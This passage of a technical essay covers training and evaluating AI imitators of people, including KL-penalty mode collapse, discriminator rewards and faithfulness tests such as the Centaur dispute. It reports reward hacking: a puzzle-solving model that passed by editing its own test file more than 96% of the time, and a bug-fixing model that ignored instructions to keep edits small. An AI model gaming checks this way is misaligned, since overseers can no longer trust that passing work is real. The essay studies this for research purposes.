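*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that the penalty often fails to preserve variety even when training works perfectly. Suppose q₀ gives two answers equally often, and one earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the best distribution makes that answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If both earn the same reward, they keep their ratio from q₀, so the penalty never restores an answer that the first stage made too rare. Penalizing forward KL instead doesn't reliably help, because coverage depends mainly on β and the size of the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. This increases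 variety, but a person rarely gives all good answers equally often.

A discriminator's reward changes during training, which gives a different result. Suppose the discriminator is perfect and the reward is log(p/q), the one that minimizes reverse KL. The best imitator is then a weighted geometric mean of the person and the first-stage imitator:

q*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^(1/(1+β)) · q₀(y|x)^(β/(1+β))

If the person says yes 80% of the time and the first-stage imitator 60%, the final imitator says yes 71% of the time with β = 1 and 79% with β = 0.1. The penalty therefore preserves the first stage's errors along with its variety, and it is worth using only because real discriminators are imperfect.

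### What the penalty leaves free

An agent that stays close to the first-stage imitator may still be far from the person. Cohen and colleagues, who showed how an agent can exploit an imitator's rare errors, also point out that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The agent and the person can both have a tiny KL divergence from the imitator while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. The team also had trouble tuning a constant KL penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL allowance for each conversation. Limiting total variation distance would be worse. Even if the reference were a perfect copy of a trusted person, the only actions that could become more likely would be those that maximize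 the reward.

The penalty can also fail to preserve variety when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) showed that as β approaches zero, the ideal result approaches the "filtered model", the first-stage model restricted to its correct answers. Suppose the first-stage model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% and wrong answers the rest. The filtered model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, so it keeps their relative frequencies.

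A real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman tested this with a model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. An answer is correct if the first and third digits match, but the model chooses the third based only on the second. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

| β | Most common outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with about 19 sequences in use |
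| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |

The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six correct sequences whose digits are not all the same. With a very small β, the trained model had a total variation distance of 0.67 from the filtered model, although the same kind of model could get within 0.37. A model that always writes the same correct answer is easy to represent, and it earns more reward than a more varied model that makes some mistakes. Dymetman describes this as a qualitative prediction for larger models.

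Experiments suggest that the penalty's effect depends on the starting model and the task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that it preserves variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, but somewhat lowers training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared it with a method that keeps rehearsing correct solutions found earlier in training. On one task, a penalty with β = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for rehearsal, and at least one of eight attempts was correct about 80% of the time with either method. On a mathematical task with the same β, at least one of eight attempts was correct 21% of the time with the penalty and 82% of the time with rehearsal.

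### Combining a discriminator with a correctness check

Damani and colleagues used a discriminator to keep outputs human-like while a separate check rewarded correctness. The reward is a product:

R(x, y) = c(x, y) · D(x, φ(y))

Here c is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The function φ selects or summarizes the part of the output that the discriminator receives, and D is the discriminator's score.

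The sum c + D could reward cheating more than honest work. Suppose an imitator can always pass the check with an exploit that the discriminator easily recognizes, so that D is near 0. An honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and gives D = 0.5. Under the sum, cheating earns about 1 and honest work earns an average of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Under the product, cheating earns almost nothing and honest work earns an average of 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. In the experiments, the choice made little difference to bug fixing, but the product was more reliable on a task with an exploitable check.

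The researchers trained the discriminator only on imitator outputs that passed the check, so it couldn't succeed just by recognizing wrong answers. Half of these outputs were recent, and half were drawn at random from all those that had passed since training began. The researchers also paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reached 80%. These measures reduced the instability in training but did not eliminate it.

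They tested the method on three tasks.

| Measure | Before | With check and discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes that pass the tests | 50% | 65% |
| Stories a judge model prefers to the human's | 2% | 22% |
| Number puzzles really solved | 20% | 60% |

In the bug-fixing experiment, the demonstrations were 22,000 fixes that people had written for faulty Python programs. Training with both the tests and the discriminator raised accuracy, and the number of tokens the model changed closely matched the human fixes. Training on the tests alone also raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. Training with the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. The size of an edit is easy to detect, but detecting whether it works requires understanding the program. The experiment skipped the usual likelihood stage because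 the human fixes didn't include the reasoning that the model was supposed to write before each fix.

**Stories.** The demonstrations were 25,000 popular stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. A story passed the check if a judge model preferred it to the human's story for the same prompt. For the final evaluation, Damani and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5. They also had it label 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and compared how often each label appeared in the imitator's stories and in the human ones.

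Stories from training on the judge alone won slightly more comparisons than those from the combined method, but they were the least varied and the least like the human ones. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, so the total variation distance for tone was at least 0.4. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. The combined method stayed much closer to the human frequencies. But this comparison of frequencies treats each feature separately, so it could miss an imitator that uses comedy and sad endings as often as people do but never in the same story.

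In the number puzzles, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returned its solution together with the file that tested it, so it could pass by editing the test. When the researchers trained a supervised model further on this flawed check, it cheated more than 96% of the time, whether β was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With the discriminator, it cheated 1% of the time.

Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. But the token penalties add up to the KL for the whole output, so a simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak. If the supervised model cheated 2% of the time, cheating every time would give a KL of log 50, or 3.9 nats. With β = 0.01, the penalty would take only 0.04 off a reward of 1.

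The puzzle demonstrations came from o4-mini, another language model, so this task doesn't test imitation of people. About 10% of the demonstrations involved cheating. The trained imitator therefore cheated less than the model it was copying, and a perfect discriminator would have pushed it to cheat more. If all the demonstrations passed the check, that discriminator would have given a cheating answer a score of about 0.86 and an honest one about 0.48. The real discriminator apparently learned to reject cheating early in training, when the imitator cheated often. After that, it had few cheating outputs to score.

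### Choosing what the discriminator receives

In the story experiment, the discriminator received short summaries instead of the stories. Another language model wrote these summaries, using at most three sentences each for plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text, it relied heavily on length. The length of the imitator's stories then swung widely during training, and fewer stories passed the check.

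A cycle like the one behind mode collapse could cause such swings, with the imitator overshooting each time the discriminator changes which length it scores higher. As long as length is enough to tell the two sources apart, training does little to teach the discriminator about plot or character.

Summaries avoid this problem but leave out real differences. Two stories with the same summary get the same score, even if one has a person's sentence rhythms and the other reads like a chatbot's. At best, training matches the distribution of summaries, and the distance between two distributions of summaries is never greater than the distance between the distributions of full texts. The final evaluation also used features such as tone, coherence and originality, which overlap with what the summaries covered, so it is better evidence that training worked as intended than that the stories would pass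 for human.

For bug fixing, the discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the finished fix, but not the imitator's reasoning. The human fixes had no written reasoning, so the discriminator could otherwise have told the imitator's fixes from the human ones just by checking whether there was any reasoning.

### Whether the result is still imitation

Adding a correctness check changes the target. If the discriminator compares the imitator's correct outputs with the person's correct outputs, the ideal imitator behaves as the person does when they succeed. For someone who succeeds 80% of the time, the forward KL from the person to that ideal is infinite, because the ideal never makes the person's mistakes. The reverse KL is only log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Such an imitator would be useful for fixing programs but not for predicting which bugs the person will miss.

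The check can still make an imitator more faithful when the person has a skill that the imitator lacks. If all the recorded human fixes pass their tests, a perfect imitator's fixes would too, so raising the pass rate from 50% to 65% brings the imitator closer to the human record. Similarly, a faithful imitator would win half of its comparisons with human stories, so a 22% win rate is closer to human than 2%. Raising the win rate beyond 50% would make the imitator less like the people it was copying.

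### Making the demonstrations easier to imitate

If the imitator cannot learn an ability, no reward can make up for that. In the block-stacking example from Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the robot's best imitation by many measures is to fail every time, even though it can stack the blocks slowly. Christiano concluded that direct imitation had no easy and principled fix for this. He thought the obvious alternative was to maximize a score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour, but he wanted to avoid the risks of maximization.

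His proposal in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is for the person to change how they do the task. It adds a human player to the adversarial game:

- Hugh, a human, must always complete the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his output look like Arthur's.
- Arthur, the imitator, trains to make its output look like Hugh's.
- Eva, the discriminator, guesses which of them produced each output.

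In the block-stacking example, Eva first learns to identify Hugh by his fast stacking. Hugh has to stack the blocks but doesn't have to be fast, so he slows down to Arthur's speed. Arthur can now match him by stacking slowly, and gains nothing by failing because Hugh never fails in this game. Since an exact match is now possible, forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence all favour the same behaviour.

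Christiano's argument that this works assumes that the game reaches an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy. Suppose Arthur still fails the task at that point:

1. Hugh always succeeds, and Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell Hugh and Arthur apart.
2. Eva's rule divides all the ways of completing the task into those it attributes to Hugh and those it attributes to Arthur.
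3. Arthur can't find a successful method in Hugh's group, or it would use that method to pass as Hugh.
4. Hugh can't find a successful method in Arthur's group, or he would use that one.

Arthur can therefore fail only if Eva can learn such a division. When Eva can't, Christiano says the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do the task, meaning that both can do it in ways Eva can't tell apart.

The behaviours Hugh and Arthur share may be much less capable than either of their full repertoires. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but an agent limited to what both can do can't move. The argument also doesn't show how to reach the equilibrium, and adversarial training can cycle without converging. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests training Eva against all of Arthur's earlier strategies as well as the latest one.

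In the same essay's video game example, a human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. If Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, the AI player may spend its time chasing stars and score few points, even if it could otherwise match the human's score. Under Christiano's proposal, the human finds out Eva's rule and stops collecting stars. Eva then looks for another difference, and the process repeats. Some differences are harder to remove, such as the paths the two players take through the game. In that case, the human could steer the AI's character with simple commands such as "move to this point", so that the paths look less human.

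This approach demands a lot from Eva, which has to recognize success at the task and use a rule that Hugh can understand well enough to change his behaviour. Christiano suggests giving Hugh detailed feedback, using a model that Hugh can inspect, or training Eva to explain its guesses. He also notes that experiments with adversarial networks show that Eva and Arthur need to stay roughly equal in ability. The essays report no experiment with a human in Hugh's role.

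The proposal also makes the imitation somewhat less faithful to the person's ordinary behaviour. Arthur learns to imitate a Hugh who stacks blocks slowly and never drops them. That is enough if the aim is an AI that completes tasks in a way a person would accept, but not if the aim is to simulate how Hugh normally behaves. Christiano thought researchers already do something similar without saying so, when they choose tasks that current systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways those systems can copy.

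Hugh may have to repeat the task many times as Eva and Arthur change, which takes a lot of human labour. If the systems can't generalize, he also has to do this for every new kind of task. Christiano expected more capable systems to need fewer rounds, because they could work out in advance how the game would go.

He also described a version that needs a human only occasionally. Arthur normally chooses an action and carries it out. Sometimes, either at random or when another system flags a possible mistake, the process pauses before Arthur acts. Hugh and Eva study the situation without seeing Arthur's choice, and Hugh can question Eva about how it will judge. He then chooses an action that does what he wants and is likely to pass for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses who chose which, scoring 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while Arthur gets the opposite score. Arthur chooses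 every action to maximize the score it would expect if Hugh checked that decision.

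## Testing whether an imitator is faithful

An imitator's score on its own training objective overstates how closely it matches the person, so the first rule is to test it with a criterion that the training did not optimize. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, show how much this can matter. They trained language models of five sizes to play three short psychology games as people do. One version was trained using likelihood alone, and the other was also trained to match people's averages on certain features of play, such as how often a player repeats a choice that has just won. A classifier then judged whether each run came from a person.

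| Features the classifier used | Taken for human, likelihood alone | Taken for human, with feature matching |
|---|---|---|
| Those matched in training | 42% | 66% |
| Other features of the same game | 34% | 39% |
| Features of a different game | 17% | 20% |

Feature matching appears to gain 24 percentage points on the features it trained on, but it gains 5 points or less on the others.

A test also needs a score for the real person, for comparison. Wang and colleagues had a judge model rate how closely each reply engaged with the conversation and fitted the user's earlier behaviour. In chat, their imitator scored higher than the real users, so a higher score on this scale can't mean a more faithful imitation. A tester can get a reference score by splitting the human records in two and testing one half as if an imitator had produced it.

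### Held-out likelihood

The easiest test to run is the average log-probability that the imitator gives to human answers it has not trained on. This test is good at finding omissions. In the earlier example of a person who answers A, B or C, imitator T never produces C, so its score falls to minus infinity as soon as a C appears among the human answers. A C has a 90% chance of appearing within 45 answers.

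The test is poor at detecting behavior that the imitator adds. For example, imitator S says D 10% of the time, though the person never says it. As an earlier example showed, an imitator whose output is 99% noise can still score well on long answers, and a tester rarely knows what a perfect imitator would score.

For an imitator trained by likelihood, this test applies the training criterion to new data, so it mainly checks for memorization. It is more informative after adversarial training, where it can reveal missing behaviour and hidden messages that the discriminator failed to detect.

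Likelihood is also useful for comparing imitators on the same answers. Naous and colleagues scored models that simulate chatbot users on conversations from a dataset not used for training. Their 8-billion-parameter user model had a loss of 2.0 nats per token, compared with 3.6 for an assistant model of the same size. They also found that training the user model from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, gave a lower loss than starting from an assistant.

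### Estimating likelihood from an imitator that only samples

An ordinary language model gives the probability of an output directly, but an image generator with hidden random inputs or a language model that thinks before it answers doesn't, because many hidden values z can lead to the same output. The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw z from the prior many times and average q(y|x, z), the probability of the person's answer given each z. But if only one z in a million makes that answer at all likely, a thousand draws will include no such z 99.9% of the time.

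Annealed importance sampling approaches the right values of z gradually. It uses a series of exponents λ that rises in small steps from 0 to 1:

1. Draw z from the prior and set a weight w to 1.
2. Raise λ to its next value, and multiply w by q(y|x, z) to the power of the increase.
3. Move z at random, using a procedure that leaves the distribution proportional to q(z|x) · q(y|x, z)^λ unchanged.
4. Return to step 2 until λ reaches 1.

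The average of w over several runs is an unbiased estimate of q(y|x). The logarithm of this average tends to be too low, and the chance that it is more than b nats too high is less than e⁻ᵇ, or under 1% for 5 nats. Running the steps backwards from a z that produced the answer gives an estimate that tends to be too high. The tester knows such a z for any answer the imitator has just generated, so the gap between the two estimates on those answers shows how accurate the method is.

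In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) applied the method to generators of handwritten digits, using 16 runs of 10,000 steps for each picture. Samples from a small GAN and from two training stages of a larger one looked much alike, but their log-likelihoods were 329, 544 and 626 nats. These values are positive because they come from probability densities, which can exceed 1. Variational autoencoders scored several hundred nats higher than the GANs. The GANs had not simply memorized their training pictures, but they missed important kinds of picture in the training data.

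These scores depend on Wu and colleagues' assumption of a fixed amount of random noise around each generated picture. Without it, nearly every real picture would have a density of zero, because a GAN turns each z into exactly one picture. The method also works only if small changes to z can make the answer gradually more likely. It wouldn't help if the answer were the product of two secret primes, because no wrong pair makes that answer more likely than any other wrong pair.

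### A freshly trained classifier

Suppose a classifier receives one answer, which is equally likely to come from the person or the imitator. It does best by naming whichever source gives that answer more often. Its accuracy is then

½ · Σ max(p(y|x), q(y|x)) = ½ + ½ · TV(p, q)

where TV is the total variation distance. The distance is 0.10 for S and 0.05 for T, which gives the accuracies of 55% and 52.5% mentioned earlier.

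The task is easier with several independent answers from the same source. A single D identifies the source as S. If none of the n answers is D, the classifier attributes them to the person, and it is wrong only when S produced all n without a D. Its accuracy is 1 − 0.9ⁿ/2. With T, a single C identifies the source as the person, since only the person gives C, and the accuracy is 1 − 0.95ⁿ/2.

| Answers from one source | Best accuracy against S | Best accuracy against T |
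|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 83% | 70% |
| 22 | 95% | 84% |
| 45 | 99.6% | 95% |

These figures are for a classifier that knows both distributions. A real tester has to train a classifier on labelled answers, then show that it beats chance on new ones. If the classifier judges answers one at a time, it needs about 4/TV² test answers for its accuracy to be two standard errors above 50%. That is 400 for S and 1,600 for T, not counting the training answers.

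The formula also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance from a classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is right on 75% of new answers, the distance is at least 0.5. Accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the distance is zero, because the classifier may be weak. An adversarially trained imitator is trained to fool its own discriminator, so the tester should train a new one, preferably of a different design. Both sets of answers should respond to the same questions. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognize the questions, or miss an imitator that gives human-like answers to the wrong questions.

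### Separating human text from machine text

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open-weight models imitate particular users when replying to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, to distinguish the replies from human messages. When the prompt contained only a description of the user, the classifier's accuracy was always at least 85%.

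Adding either relevant earlier posts or ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt made the imitators harder to detect. Under the best settings, detection accuracy for base models was mostly between 75% and 85%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.5. Assistant-tuned models were generally easier to detect than base models, and the only 70-billion-parameter model was no more human-like than the small ones. Training on the users' messages helped several assistant-tuned models but often made base models easier to detect. Emotional tone was one of the most persistent differences between the imitators and people.

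Some of this detectability may come from how the researchers ran the models. They asked for one-sentence replies, though real users can write more, and sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes even a perfectly trained imitator too predictable. They also compared the replies with randomly chosen human messages rather than human replies to the same posts, so the comparison did not test whether a reply suited its post.

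In a further experiment, each model wrote 20 replies to a post, and a second classifier, which used simple features such as word length and punctuation, picked the one most likely to pass for human. BERT's accuracy usually fell by another 5 to 10 percentage points, so the gain carried over to a different kind of classifier. But on Reddit, the chosen replies had a median similarity in meaning of 0.19 to the user's real reply, compared with 0.36 when the researchers picked the most similar of the 20.

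Pagan and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the human said. The claim about saying what the human said is hard to judge without knowing how similar two replies from the same user to the same post would be.

Classifiers can also use how someone carries out a task. Rmus and colleagues compared 97 people with 150 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 short tasks. The models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the tasks. The researchers then trained classifiers and measured the chance that a classifier would rate a random person as more human than a random model run. On those 13 tasks, the chance averaged 0.55 when the classifier used only the score and 0.88 when it used features such as the order of clicks or the response to a loss.

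### Human judges

People can notice things that no one thought to measure, such as a joke in bad taste. They also miss a lot, as the near-even win rates of Wang and colleagues' simulated speakers showed. Tests with human judges are also usually small. Wang and colleagues collected 600 judgements for each imitator in each setting, which gave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, too wide to detect T reliably even with perfect judges.

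A win rate well above 50% also shows that the imitator differs from people. Rmus and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

### Feature frequencies and variety

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show how the imitator's outputs differ from people's. To find out, a tester can label a few hundred outputs from each source for features such as tone, length or type of ending, and compare how often each label appears. A clear difference on any feature shows that the imitation is unfaithful. An imitator can still be unfaithful when the frequencies match, because it may combine the features in unusual ways.

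Small samples differ by chance. If a feature has five equally common values, two sets of 200 stories by the same person will differ by a total variation distance of about 0.08 on average. A perfect imitator's stories would differ from the person's by the same average amount, so the tester should compare the imitator's distance directly with the distance between two samples of the person's own stories.

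The variety of an imitator's outputs should also be compared with the human level. Damani and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature in the imitator's stories and treated higher entropy as better, but a faithful imitator's entropy should be neither lower nor higher than the human level. Most of these comparisons pool answers to different questions, which can hide an imitator that always repeats its answer when given the same question again. Sampling many answers to the same question reveals this problem, and the birthday test can estimate the number of distinct outputs when there are too many to list.

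### Long unaided runs: the case of Centaur

Some faults appear only when the imitator continues from its own earlier choices. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays out more often for the first 50 choices, and machine B pays out more often after that. The player starts with A and switches once to B, at a random point between choices 51 and 60.

An imitator that repeats its previous choice 99% of the time, whatever the machines pay, has an average loss of 0.056 nats per choice on the player's record, compared with 0.023 for a perfect imitator. When the repeating imitator plays by itself, it never switches in 37% of runs, and it switches exactly once, at the right time, in only 4%.

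This distinction is central to a dispute over Centaur, a language model intended to predict and simulate people in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They made Centaur by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the records of 90% of the participants by maximum likelihood, computing the loss only on the people's choices. On the remaining participants, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for specialized psychological models. At these losses, the models typically gave the person's actual choice probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively.

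Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur by feeding its own earlier choices back to it. In the horizon task, players make four instructed choices between two options, then one or six free choices. Centaur's average reward was 54.12 (standard deviation 2.89), and people's was 52.78 (standard deviation 2.90). The researchers counted averages within 3 points of each other as equivalent, a generous margin because it is about one standard deviation of the human scores. Centaur also explored uncertain options to a similar degree as people. In another task, it reproduced both the average and the spread of people's strategies.

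Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, compared prediction with unaided play in three tasks.

| Task | Comparison data | Predicting the next choice | Playing unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options whose payoffs swap after 50 of 100 choices | 32 runs of a simulated learner | Better than Llama | Switched less clearly than Llama; some runs never adapted |
| Horizon task | 31 people | About as good as a specialized model | Didn't respond to the number of choices left as people do |
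| Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes | 375 students, a fifth of them held out | Worse than a specialized model | Many more errors than people |

Centaur's training data included the horizon task and tasks much like the one in the first comparison, but not the card task. The first comparison shows that Centaur can fail to adapt, but it doesn't measure how much Centaur differs from people, because the reference data came from a simple learning formula.

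The two teams' results on the horizon task are compatible because the teams measured different things. Binz and colleagues looked at total reward and exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the player chose the better option at each point in the game. A player who goes from choosing the better option 60% of the time to 80% can earn about as much as one who stays at 70%.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned what Centaur's good likelihoods show. They took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models in all four tasks. When they removed everything except the earlier choices, it did so in two. A good likelihood can therefore come partly from patterns such as people's tendency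 to repeat themselves. The test with the false order is weaker evidence, because it was clear from the record that the participant wasn't following the order, and a good predictor should rely on the record. Centaur also predicted best with the original text, so it did use the context.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more positive, describing data from models like Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. In Rmus and colleagues' three games, a classifier labelled 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with 20% or less for the three assistants. But they had not trained the classifier on Centaur's runs, and one trained on them might detect more.

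An imperfect imitator can still be good enough for a particular use. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents develop theories of how people choose between two products, using only choices simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' mean squared errors in predicting the share of people who chose each product were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic theories. Theories developed from those ten human experiments had errors of 0.018.

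Jagadish and colleagues point out that the choices in this task were independent and players received no feedback, so errors could not build up, as they can in Namazova and colleagues' tasks. The simulation also only needed to be accurate enough to show which theory was better. A tester should therefore run an imitator for as long as its users will, with the same kind of feedback. For a simulated chatbot user, that includes checking whether it ever ends the conversation. Naous and colleagues tested this because earlier work had found that assistants playing users rarely end conversations.

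### Searching for acts the human never takes

Random samples seldom reveal rare faults, so a tester should also look for them deliberately. The tester first lists things the person can't or wouldn't do, then creates situations that invite them. For example, the tester could offer a ten-year warehouse lease to the imitator of the shopkeeper who plans one week ahead.

Naous and colleagues built a test of this kind for simulated users and tried it with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The simulated user asks a question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user who needed help wouldn't supply it, but an imitator that slips back into the assistant's role might.

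When the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur for superhuman behaviour, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and could be induced to give reaction times of 1 millisecond, according to a *Science* article quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic human cognitive limits. Binz and colleagues had themselves run one test for human limits, in which Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, much as people do.

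If the imitator is a language model, the tester can often calculate how likely an act is instead of sampling. This works when the act has a fixed wording, such as a command that deletes a folder. An act with a probability of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 samples to find with 95% confidence, but a single calculation gives its probability. The calculation covers only that wording, though, and the same act may have many others.

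If testers search for a fault and find it, they have proved that the imitator has it, but not how often it will occur in use, because they chose the situations. Failing to find it is weaker evidence, because the fault may be common in a situation nobody tried.

### Which test finds which fault

| Fault | Objective that tends to cause it | Test that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare acts the person never takes | Maximum likelihood, variational | Targeted search |
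| Frequent junk in long outputs | Maximum likelihood | Fresh classifier on whole outputs |
| Confident guesses where the person knew the answer | Maximum likelihood | Questions the person can answer |
| Failure to recover from its own mistakes | Maximum likelihood | Long unaided runs |
| Several strategies merged into one | Variational, with a heavy penalty on the hidden step | Frequencies of each strategy |
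| Whole kinds of answer missing | Adversarial | Held-out likelihood, feature frequencies |
| Differences the discriminator can't detect | Adversarial | Held-out likelihood |
| Answers more typical than the person's | Reward from a fixed judge | Repeated sampling of the same question |
| Tricks that raise the judge's score | Reward from a fixed judge | Fresh classifier, human judges |
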